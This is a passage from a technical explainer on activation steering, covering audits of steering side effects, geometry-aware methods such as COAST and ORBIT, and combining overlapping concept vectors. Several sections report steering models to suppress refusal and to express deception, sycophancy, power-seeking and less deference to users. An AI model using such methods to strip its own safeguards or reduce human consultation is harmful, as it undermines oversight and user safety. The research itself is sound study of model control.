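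If the ratio is still clearly higher for the real data, the operator can try both paths on new prompts. Both paths should change the hidden state in the same way, either by adding to it or by replacing the same components, and they should be compared at the same level of the target concept. The curve is worth keeping if its intermediate outputs are better by enough to justify the extra computation. For 2,000 personas, collecting the hidden states took about 45 minutes per model on a machine with four GPUs, and estimating the geometry took another 15 minutes. Finding a path then took less than a millisecond. Curveball also requires extra computation during generation, because it must map the hidden state into the larger space and back for every token.

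## Measuring and predicting side effects on other behaviours

Most of the tests so far checked for only a few unwanted changes, such as capital letters, incoherent text or a shift of probability to unrelated words. But a vector that makes answers more concise might also make the model less likely to ask questions or refuse harmful requests, and a test of coherence would miss both changes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects by steering Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B toward one behaviour at a time and measuring 67 behaviours each time.

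### Auditing one vector

The behaviours range from asking clarifying questions and commenting code to showing empathy and detecting harmful intent. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it. Someone with a single vector to check can follow the same procedure:

1. Write prompts that give each behaviour a chance to appear. Ong and colleagues used 96, with 16 from each of six contexts. "Book me a flight" invites clarifying questions, for example, and a question about how password attacks work makes refusal an option without asking for it.
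2. Find the widest range of strengths, from subtracting the vector to adding it, at which the text does not degenerate.
3. Generate four answers to each prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths.
4. Have a separate language model score every answer on every behaviour. The researchers used Gemma-4-31B, which scored most behaviours from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores, then average the slopes over all prompts.

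The slope of the line is

Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where s is an answer's score, α its steering strength and ᾱ the average strength. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for empathy are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The slope is then 1.7/10, or 0.17, so empathy rises by 0.68 points over the whole range. Someone who only adds the vector uses half of that range and should expect about half the change.

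An audit of one vector requires 96 × 5 × 4 = 1,920 answers. Ong and colleagues repeated the audit for every behaviour, which took about 128,000 answers per model. They put the results in a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to steer, and the researchers counted side effects only for those.

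### Separating side effects from chance

The slope varies between prompts, so the average can differ from zero by chance. To test this, one divides the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the slopes divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the slopes for 96 prompts average 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√96, or about 0.020, and the average is 2.9 standard errors from zero. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero if the true average were zero, which here is about 0.4 per cent.

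An audit runs the test for 66 other behaviours. With the usual threshold of 5 per cent, about three of them would pass even if the vector had no side effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ 0.05 × k / 66

where k is its rank. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant, and on average no more than about 5 per cent of them should be false. If the last one has rank 20, for instance, the threshold is 0.015. Ong and colleagues applied the correction to all of the more than 3,000 pairs in each model at once.

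The audit also tested steering with random directions. Even at 7.5 times the usual strength, these changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, far less than the smallest effect the audit could detect, about 0.1. This control covered only six cases. It also can't rule out that any vector along which hidden states naturally vary would cause side effects, even if the vector isn't meaningful, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to most directions the model uses. Steering with random directions drawn with the same covariance as the hidden states would test this.

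The measured effects were fairly stable. Matrices from two separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and nearly all of the 100 largest effects had the same sign in both halves. Differences between contexts were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.28 in Gemma-3-4B. With 16 prompts per context, an audit can show that a vector reduces empathy overall, but it can't reliably show whether the reduction is larger in tutoring than in customer support.

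### A third to a half of all pairs

Steering had a significant side effect in 33 per cent of the tested pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 50 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for explaining policies raised initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. The vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the one for detecting harmful intent changed only nine.

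Many of these effects follow one pattern. Some vectors make the model take more initiative and give more examples and background explanation, while others make it terse. This pattern, scaled or reversed for each vector, accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in each model's matrix.

Differences in response length explain at most 19 per cent of the variance, and the pattern remained when the researchers removed the relationship between length and score. Overlap between the judge's scales does not explain the pattern either, because the strongest pattern in unsteered answers accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variance in their scores.

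A quick check for longer or more detailed answers would therefore detect some of a vector's effects, but about half of the significant side effects lie mostly outside the pattern. For the four core safety behaviours, the pattern accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the squared effects in the Gemma models and 60 per cent in Qwen, so an operator who cares about refusal has to measure it directly.

### Why no inner product can predict every sign

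Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Each model had 39 to 95 pairs of behaviours whose effects on each other had opposite signs, or 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs with significant effects both ways. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts at random, the signs of both effects reappeared in both halves at least 95 per cent of the time.

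A cosine cannot predict such a reversal, because the cosine between the vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty is the same in either order. Changing the inner product doesn't help. For any symmetric matrix M,

v_AᵀMv_B = v_BᵀMv_A

so the predicted effect of A on B always has the same sign as the predicted effect of B on A. One of the two predictions must be wrong whenever the real effects have opposite signs.

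The causal inner product is also symmetric, so it has the same limitation. Ong and colleagues steered at middle layers and scored whole answers, so their results do not contradict the theory, which is about the last layer. But they show that no choice of M can extend the theory to all of these behaviours.

Asymmetry is only part of the problem, however. If 26 per cent of the pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could still predict 87 per cent of the signs correctly, by getting one right in each of those pairs and both right in all the others. Actual cosines explain much less than this would suggest. The table gives the share of variance in side effects that they explained for behaviours left out of the fit:

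| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Whitened cosine, at best | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The whitened cosine uses the covariance of unsteered hidden states at the steered layer rather than the covariance of the unembedding vectors, so it does not directly test the causal inner product. Whitening helped considerably in the Gemma models but hurt slightly in Qwen. An operator would need the matrix of side effects to know whether to whiten, and would then not need a cosine to predict them.

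The cosine similarity between a new vector and the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the new vector's measured effect on refusal in any of the three models. Some practitioners nevertheless treat a low cosine similarity as a sign that the new vector is safe.

### Where cosines do carry information

Cosines have predicted side effects better in some smaller tests. *PERSONA* (2026) examined the vectors for nervousness and carelessness, which have a correlation of 0.60. Steering toward nervousness also made the model more careless, but this side effect was only 18 per cent as large as the main effect. The cosine predicted the sign of the side effect correctly but its size poorly, and this was only one pair.

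*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed two vectors for each emotion in a speech model, using separate groups of speakers, as a baseline for judging whether the cosine between two emotions is high. The two vectors for anger had a cosine of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. For sadness, the cosine between its own two vectors exceeded that with any other emotion by 0.58. This margin separated the emotions that steering could reach from those it could not. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers, so an operator should compare vectors made from different examples.

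Ong and colleagues also used cosines to predict the side effects of a new vector. They found the most similar vector they had already tested and copied its row of the matrix. This predicted the ranking of side effects better than any method that used no earlier measurements. Similar vectors therefore tend to have similar side effects, even though their cosine poorly predicts how they affect each other's behaviours.

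### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast needs no steered text. It treats the steered and measured behaviours differently, as the log-odds formula does at the last layer. The steered behaviour supplies a vector v to add, and the measured behaviour supplies a linear probe r to read the result. The probe works four to five layers higher up, where the vector will have changed, so the forecast also needs a matrix W that estimates this change. The predicted side effect is

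⟨Wv, r⟩

which is the ordinary dot product of Wv with r.

To fit W and the probes, the researchers collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers from each model and had the judge score them. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. W predicts the higher layer's hidden state from the steered layer's, and each probe predicts a behaviour's score from the higher layer's hidden state.

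Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and W has rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 1). Let the vector for thoroughness be (1, 0), with probe (1, 0), and the vector for disclosing uncertainty be (0.6, 0.8), with probe (0, 1).

| Steered behaviour | v | Wv | Effect on thoroughness | Effect on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.2, 1.1) | −0.2 | 1.1 |

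The vectors have a cosine of 0.6, which suggests that each behaviour should increase the other. But the forecast predicts that thoroughness increases the disclosure of uncertainty, while disclosing uncertainty reduces thoroughness. The two effects can have opposite signs because each prediction uses a different vector and a different probe. The predicted reduction in thoroughness also depends on W. Without W, the thoroughness probe would give (0.6, 0.8) a score of 0.6, which predicts an increase.

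### How accurate the forecast is

For each vector, the researchers predicted how all the other behaviours would change and compared the ranking with the measured one. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The table shows the average rank correlations for steering vectors left out of the fit:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
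| Ordinary cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with W | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the most similar tested vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast is better than either cosine but far below the ceiling. When the researchers included all 67 behaviours, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30, and in Gemma-3-12B the probe did slightly better without W.

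Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Replacing Wv with the actual change in the hidden state, measured by steering the model, improved the correlation to 0.447 in Gemma-3-12B but made it slightly worse in the other two models. The probes were trained on natural text, so a probe that detects a behaviour there may not detect it after steering. This resembles the earlier finding that a good probe is not necessarily a good steering vector.

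The forecast is better at predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. For the 10 per cent of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. But the ordinary cosine got 66 to 75 per cent right on its own top 10 per cent, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in any model. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

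It is less useful for finding the largest side effects. The 10 per cent of effects it ranked highest included only about a fifth of the 10 per cent that measured largest. The size of an effect depends more on the measured behaviour, which alone explains 34 to 49 per cent of the variance, than on the steered behaviour, which explains 5 to 15 per cent. Some behaviours change easily whichever vector is added, while others may have little room to change. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found a similar pattern in the behaviours being steered. Vectors for anger and exaggeration had large effects in a Qwen model, but a vector for talkativeness had little effect because the model was already talkative.

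All of these results depend on a language model as judge. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but two language models could share the same mistakes. Agreement with a human rater was much weaker. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model, and the judge reached the required correlation of 0.70 on only four. It agreed well with the rater on empathy and harmful intent, but the lowest correlation was 0.30. An operator should therefore read a sample of answers for any behaviour that would affect the decision to use a vector.

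For a single vector, the forecast also saves little work. Fitting it takes 1,288 to 2,039 scored answers, while a direct audit takes 1,920 and is far more reliable. The forecast becomes worthwhile when there are dozens of candidate vectors, because W and the probes can be reused for all of them. It can then help choose which to audit first.

### Different methods, different side effects

Ong and colleagues used only one steering method. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured the effects on 18 datasets that also cover social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, morality and political views. Steering a model to refuse less shows how easily someone with access to the weights could disable its safeguards, though less refusal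 is not itself a safety goal.

They measure side effects with entanglement, the square root of the average squared change on the datasets unrelated to the goal. If one of ten such datasets changes by 30 percentage points and the others stay the same, entanglement is √(900/10), or about 9.5 points. Because the changes are squared, an unintended improvement counts as much as an equal deterioration. They then divide effectiveness, the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, by entanglement. The table gives the range of this ratio across the three models. A negative ratio means that steering moved the target behaviour the wrong way.

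| Method | Less refusal | Less hallucination | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the difference of means (DIM) | 4.6 to 6.7 (two models) | −0.7 to 0.5 | 5.2 to 6.9 |
| Replace it with a typical value (ACE) | 6.0 to 9.7 | −1.0 to 1.2 | 2.0 to 4.2 |
| Add the difference of means (CAA) | 0.0 to 0.9 | 0.0 to 0.8 | −0.4 to 4.3 |
| Add a PCA direction at one layer | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
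| Add PCA directions at several layers (LAT) | −0.7 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 8.4 |

No method was best for every goal. For bias, no method achieved more than 20 per cent of the possible improvement, so the high ratios are less impressive than they look. A vector with little effect can still have a high ratio if its side effects are even smaller.

The first three methods all start from a difference of means but gave very different results for refusal, so something besides the direction also matters. This comparison does not identify what, because the methods differ in several ways. CAA uses multiple-choice prompts and adds its vector at one layer, only at tokens after the user's instruction, whereas DIM removes the direction at every token and layer.

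Side effects also depended on the behaviour measured. Reasoning hardly changed, with an average entanglement below 2 points, so a benchmark of reasoning ability would have missed most of the damage. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable, in one case deteriorating by 76 per cent. Suppressing refusal often made moral judgements worse, by up to 26 per cent, but the effect was severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the steering method and goal are the same.

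Siu and colleagues tested two ways to limit side effects. The first discards any combination of layer and strength that changes the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The second, conditional steering, intervenes only when the prompt's hidden state is similar enough to a reference vector. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its side effects were nearly as small as those of filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias, because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold and the method intervened too often.

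These tests covered only the first 64 tokens of each answer, so they could miss side effects that develop later in a conversation. Siu and colleagues suggest that side effects arise because models store more concepts than they have dimensions, but they present this as a hypothesis they cannot test with their data.

### Choosing the least damaging push

It would be better to avoid side effects when computing the push than to discover them afterwards. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST for this purpose. Let h be the original hidden state, x the steered one and f the direction of some other feature. Steering changes that feature by f·(x − h). The average of the square of this change over all other features, which the researchers call collateral damage, is

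(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. COAST looks for the x that makes this as small as possible while having a chosen cosine with the steering direction d and the same length as h.

Nobody can list all of a model's features, so the researchers estimate Σ from hidden states. They rescale each hidden state h from 100,000 tokens of web text to length 1, then average hhᵀ over the tokens. They assume that changes do more damage along directions in which ordinary hidden states have large components.

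If we ignore the length requirement, the change that causes the least damage for a given movement along d is proportional to Σ⁻¹d. Suppose Σ has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and d points along (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) causes damage of 4 + 1 = 5. Adding (0.4, 1.6) moves the hidden state equally far along d but causes damage of only 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2, because it relies more on the second coordinate, where changes cause less damage. Σ⁻¹d has the same form as the clean steering vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, with hidden states in place of unembedding vectors.

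*FishBack* gives a general formula for how much damage the wrong geometry adds. If G is the matrix that measures the true damage, M the one used to choose the step and q the direction that measures the concept, the ratio of the resulting damage to the smallest possible damage is

(qᵀM⁻¹GM⁻¹q)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀM⁻¹q)²

In the example, M is the identity for Euclidean steering, G is Σ and q is (1, 1), so the ratio is 5 × 1.25 / 4, or 1.56. This is the highest possible ratio when the side effect of a change of a given size varies by a factor of four between directions. The choice of geometry can therefore matter a lot only if changes in some directions have much larger side effects than changes in others.

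The length requirement restricts x to a sphere, like the points at one latitude on a globe. If changes in all directions do equal damage, it is best to rotate h straight toward d, which is the spherical steering that Aparin and Gaintseva tested. Otherwise, COAST starts from this rotated state and moves along the sphere in the direction that reduces the damage fastest. Nguyen and colleagues prove that following this path continuously leads to the best solution, but they took only one step in their experiments.

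They tested the method by suppressing refusal in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At the same success rate, COAST was up to 20 percentage points more accurate on general benchmarks than adding a vector. But the comparison with plain rotation is the one that isolates the effect of Σ, and there the differences were small:

| Model | Success: rotation | Success: COAST | Accuracy: rotation | Accuracy: COAST |
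|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

These percentages are averages over a range of strengths. Each of the six benchmarks has only 100 questions, so the differences in accuracy could easily be chance. Most of COAST's advantage over adding a vector must therefore come from features it shares with rotation. Both methods preserve the length of the hidden state, and both keep each token's target cosine between plus and minus the size of its current cosine. A token with a cosine of 0.2 can end up anywhere from 0.2 to −0.2, so both methods can weaken or reverse a token's component along d but never increase its size. That suits removing refusal, but the results may not carry over to strengthening a behaviour.

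Nguyen and colleagues also report that collateral damage and benchmark accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 in Qwen2.5-14B. But they compared different steering strengths, and stronger steering both increases the damage score and lowers accuracy. The ordinary distance between h and x might have predicted the drop in accuracy equally well, but they did not test this.

Minimizing this kind of damage could also weaken the intended effect. The change Σ⁻¹d resembles the adjusted probe in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, which steered truthfulness much less effectively than the difference of means did. COAST's single step probably keeps it close enough to rotation to avoid most of this loss of effectiveness, but also limits how much damage it can prevent. To test whether a full solution is worthwhile, researchers would need to compare it with rotation at the same level of the target behaviour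 and check both for changes in other behaviours as well as lost accuracy.

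## Steering toward several concepts whose directions overlap

Operators often want several changes at once, such as making a support assistant both warmer and more concise. The simplest method is to add one steering vector for each concept. But if two vectors overlap, each also shifts the model's activations along the other's direction.

Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866) be two concept directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5. We can score a steering vector on each concept by taking the vector's dot product with that concept's direction. Adding a alone scores 1 on a and 0.5 on b. Adding both gives (1.5, 0.866), which scores 1.5 on each, although we wanted 1. If we want more of a and less of b, the overlap weakens the push instead, so a − b scores only 0.5 on a and −0.5 on b.

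Overlaps of this size are common. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the cosines between vectors for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B, including 0.46 for casual and empathetic and −0.45 for concise and expert. Vectors can also differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 in another set of traits, so the longest can dominate when they are simply added together.

### Four ways to correct the sum

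Orthogonalization removes the part of b that lies along a. This leaves (0, 0.866), which we lengthen to (0, 1) before adding it to a. We could equally keep b and change a, or rotate both vectors apart by the same amount until they are at a right angle. Joint solving instead looks for weights p and q that give pa + qb the intended score on both directions:

p + 0.5q = 1

0.5p + q = 1

Both weights are 2/3, so joint solving simply adds the original vectors at two-thirds strength.

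| Method | Vector added | Score on a | Score on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1.5, 0.866) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Keep a, orthogonalize b | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.37 |
| Keep b, orthogonalize a | (1.37, 0.37) | 1.37 | 1 |
| Rotate both equally | (1.22, 0.71) | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Solve for both | (1, 0.577) | 1 | 1 |

Joint solving is the one method that gives a score of 1 on both directions, but it is the best method only if these scores, which are dot products with each steering vector, determine the model's behaviour. It therefore uses steering vectors in place of probes, which Yao and colleagues warn against. If each vector instead changes its own concept by a fixed amount and leaves the other alone, the plain sum is already correct, and reducing it to two-thirds strength would steer too weakly.

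If we orthogonalize b against a, we assume that the part they share belongs entirely to the first concept and that the second concept depends only on what remains of b. Reversing the order assigns the shared part to the second concept, and rotating both vectors divides it equally. We cannot determine which assumption is right from the cosine between a and b.

Opposite targets require a longer vector. To score 1 on a and −1 on b, we need weights of 2 and −2, which give a vector of length 2, compared with 1.15 when both targets are 1. At a cosine of 0.87, the length would be almost 4. As with the corrected vectors for a single concept, adding such a long vector can cause more side effects elsewhere.

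### Orthogonal personality vectors still interfere

The Big Five personality traits are a natural test because their vectors overlap considerably. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) found a cosine of 0.68 between extraversion and openness, and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. Making all five directions orthogonal weakened steering substantially, so they orthogonalized only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They suggest that the shared parts help the model write coherently, but they give no figures for the loss.

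*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) provides such figures for Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. The researchers compared the original trait directions with five versions that reduced or removed the overlap. They steered one trait at a time, both positively and negatively, asked the model interview questions from a personality inventory, and had GPT-4o-mini rate each trait in the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the Llama results after the researchers rotated all five directions to make them orthogonal. Each number is the rating under positive steering minus the rating under negative steering.

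| Change in | Openness vector | Conscientiousness vector | Extraversion vector | Agreeableness vector | Neuroticism vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

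The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than openness. Averaged over the five vectors, the largest side effect fell only from 3.08 to 2.86 in Llama and from 2.62 to 2.24 in Ministral. The effect on the intended trait barely changed, from 3.08 to 3.14 in Llama and from 2.40 to 2.29 in Ministral. Strict orthogonality therefore does not always weaken steering, but it did little to separate the traits here.

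The answers did become less fluent. For openness in Llama, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 out of 5 under positive steering and from 3.8 to about 2.8 under negative steering. The figures for the original vectors come from the earlier paper, so differences between the two experiments could explain part of the decline.

Some of the interference may also come from the judge, which may rate curious, sociable and kind answers well on every trait. The table broadly fits this pattern. Each figure appears to average only eight to ten answers. Human ratings of a larger sample would show how much of the interference readers would notice.

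In Llama, orthogonalizing the vectors one after another made some of them lower the traits they were meant to raise. The conscientiousness vector lowered conscientiousness by 3.00 points, and the extraversion vector lowered extraversion by 3.13. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the steps, but some software for this calculation can also reverse a vector's sign. They report that at least one vector retained −1.00 of its original signal, which is what a sign reversal would produce. Operators should compare each orthogonalized vector with the original and flip it if their cosine is negative.

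### Low cosines in a 35-billion-parameter model

Vectors that are almost orthogonal to begin with can also affect the same behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen model on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features and converted their weights into steering vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk-taking and deference. No two of these vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086.

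All five nevertheless made the model less likely to ask for help. The table gives the average number of calls per task for three of the vectors at a strength of 2:

| Vector | Requests to the user | Other tool calls | Tasks without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Tool use | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Deference | 0.38 | 1.22 | 46% |

The deference vector made the model consult the user less, the opposite of its intended effect. The vectors differed mainly in which tools the model used instead of asking the user. At each vector's best setting, the model both ran code and searched the web under the autonomy vector, while 88 per cent of its calls under the tool-use vector were web searches.

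Yap concludes that all five vectors affect one general tendency to act or to ask. The persistence and risk-taking vectors are weak evidence for this. They raised the autonomy measure by 1.29 standard deviations, more than the autonomy vector's 0.94. But a task counts as autonomous whenever the model makes no request to the user, even if the model did nothing. Both vectors mostly suppressed tool calls, so the increase may largely reflect inaction. The deference measure is the reverse of the autonomy measure, so it adds no separate evidence.

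The low cosines are also less informative than they seem, because most of the vectors came from different layers. Only the tool-use and risk-taking vectors shared a layer, and their cosine was −0.065. But the autonomy and tool-use vectors came from neighbouring layers, where hidden states are usually similar. Their cosine was only 0.074, even though steering with either vector clearly replaced requests to the user with other actions.

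Making two steering vectors orthogonal does not guarantee that their effects are separate, because the vectors can share the part that affects behaviour and differ in parts that have little effect on later layers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random orthogonal directions to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. On 100 prompts, the altered vectors steered almost exactly like the originals, with average differences of about 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. Yet if the original vector and the random directions all have length 1, two altered versions of the same vector have a cosine of only about 0.5 with each other.

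### When plain addition works

*PERSONA* reports much better results from adding and subtracting ordinary personality vectors. It computes each vector as the difference in mean activations between the model's answers to prompts that encourage a trait and its answers to prompts that discourage it. It adds the vectors at one layer and has GPT-4.1-mini rate the model's answers to scenarios based on a personality inventory.

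Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" gave high ratings for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the "compassionate" vector instead kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. On a separate benchmark of personality expression, the method averaged 9.60, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning.

Joint solving would overcorrect in the earlier example of nervousness and carelessness, where the vectors have a cosine of 0.60 but the side effect was only 18 per cent of the main effect. If the reverse effect is the same size, adding both vectors gives each trait 1.18 times the intended effect. Joint solving would reduce both strengths to 1/1.6, or 0.625, of their original values, giving each trait only 0.74 of the intended effect.

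These results are consistent with the interference that Bhandari and colleagues found. The published results for vector arithmetic cover only the traits that each operation was meant to change, so other traits could have changed too.

### Training each vector to expect the others

Plain addition also doesn't account for how a vector added at one layer affects later layers. For example, a vector added at layer 10 changes the hidden states at layer 15, where the next vector is added. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) address this with Sequential Adaptive Steering in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. They train a probe for the first trait on ordinary hidden states and use its weights as a steering vector. They then train the next probe on a mixture of ordinary hidden states and states that the earlier vector has shifted by random amounts.

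The random shifts carry no information about the new trait, so the probe learns to give them little weight. If the earlier shift lies along a, a new probe that would otherwise point along b should turn toward (0, 1). This resembles orthogonalizing b against a, except that the data determine how far the probe turns, and the shift includes any changes from the layers in between. The order of the traits can still matter.

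To test the method, the researchers steered Llama-3-8B toward high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism at once, while trying to keep the other two traits neutral. GPT-4 rated the answers. The method moved all three traits as intended. Chaining independently trained probes made the text incoherent before the traits changed much. The method also achieved higher personality scores than the independent probes at the same perplexity.

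The independent probes are a weak baseline, because probe weights often steer poorly even when used one at a time. A stronger baseline would use a difference of means for each trait, with strengths tuned for the combination. The test also limited answers to 20 tokens, so it does not show whether the profile lasts through a longer reply.

### ORBIT rotates toward all the concepts at once

ORBIT avoids the problem of vectors adding up to too large a push by keeping the length of the hidden state fixed. It works as follows:

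1. For each concept, take the difference of means and the main remaining direction in which the pairs' differences vary.
2. Find the subspace that contains all these directions, and split each token's hidden state into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it.
3. Take the dot product of the hidden state with each concept's difference of means, scaled to length 1. For every concept with a negative result, multiply its direction by the size of that result, and add up these weighted directions.
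4. Rotate the inside part to point along the total. Leave the outside part unchanged.

With only our two directions a and b, if a token scores −1 on both, the part of its hidden state inside the subspace is (−1, −0.577). The two weights are equal, so ORBIT rotates this part toward a + b and gets (1, 0.577), which scores 1 on both. If no score is negative, ORBIT leaves the token unchanged. It can also add a small push after the rotation, and the strength of this push is the only one the operator has to tune.

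Ghasemi and colleagues tested single traits, pairs and triples from a set of five: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. A language model rated each target trait from 0 to 10. The table compares ORBIT's average scores with those from adding differences of means.

| Traits at once | Llama-3.2-3B: sum | Llama-3.2-3B: ORBIT | Qwen2.5-7B: sum | Qwen2.5-7B: ORBIT | Llama-3.1-8B: sum | Llama-3.1-8B: ORBIT |
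|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.69 | 3.99 | 2.89 | 3.48 | 2.20 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 4.03 | 1.69 | 3.44 | 2.27 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 3.75 | 1.84 | 3.18 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

ORBIT was better even with a single trait, where overlap plays no role. The researchers think this is because a rotation can safely act at every layer, whereas repeated additions make the text incoherent. But its average lead grew from 0.87 points with one trait to about 1.46 with two or three, so its way of combining traits seems to help too. The advantage was smaller for conversational tones, and with three tones at once, addition scored slightly higher in two of the three models.

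ORBIT can still strengthen one concept at the expense of another when their directions oppose each other. For example, the cosine between concise and expert is −0.45. If a token scores −1 on concise and 1 on expert, and we again ignore the additional directions, ORBIT rotates the token fully toward concise, which changes its scores to 1.17 and −0.53. The next rotation can adjust for the new negative score, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the two concepts will end up balanced.

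### Setting a level instead of adding a push

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) move each token to a chosen level of the concept, so tokens that already express it strongly need a smaller push. A setting of −1 corresponds to the average position of examples without the concept, and 1 to that of examples with it. They also test a range of strengths in advance and rescale the settings to the part of that range where the behaviour rises steadily.

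When two concept directions overlap, setting the score on one changes the score on the other. For example, suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866), and we want a score of 1 on both. Starting from zero, adding a brings the score on a to 1 and the score on b to 0.5. Adding 0.5b then raises the score on b to 1, but it also raises the score on a to 1.25. Only the concept adjusted last gets its exact level. Repeating both adjustments many times would lead to (1, 0.577), where both scores are 1.

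The researchers remove the dependence on order by describing each hidden state in terms of how much of a and b it contains. They call these coordinates orthogonal because changing the amount of a doesn't change the amount of b. But the vectors themselves are still not orthogonal, so a + b, the result of setting both amounts to 1, still scores 1.5 on each direction.

They tested pairs of behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, including seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.87. They measured how much the log-odds of one behaviour varied as they changed the setting for the other. For pairs with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, the average standard deviations were:

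| Method | Variation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 1.508 |
| Set levels, measured behaviour first | 0.975 |
| Set levels, measured behaviour last | 0.355 |
| Set levels in the new coordinates | 0.827 |

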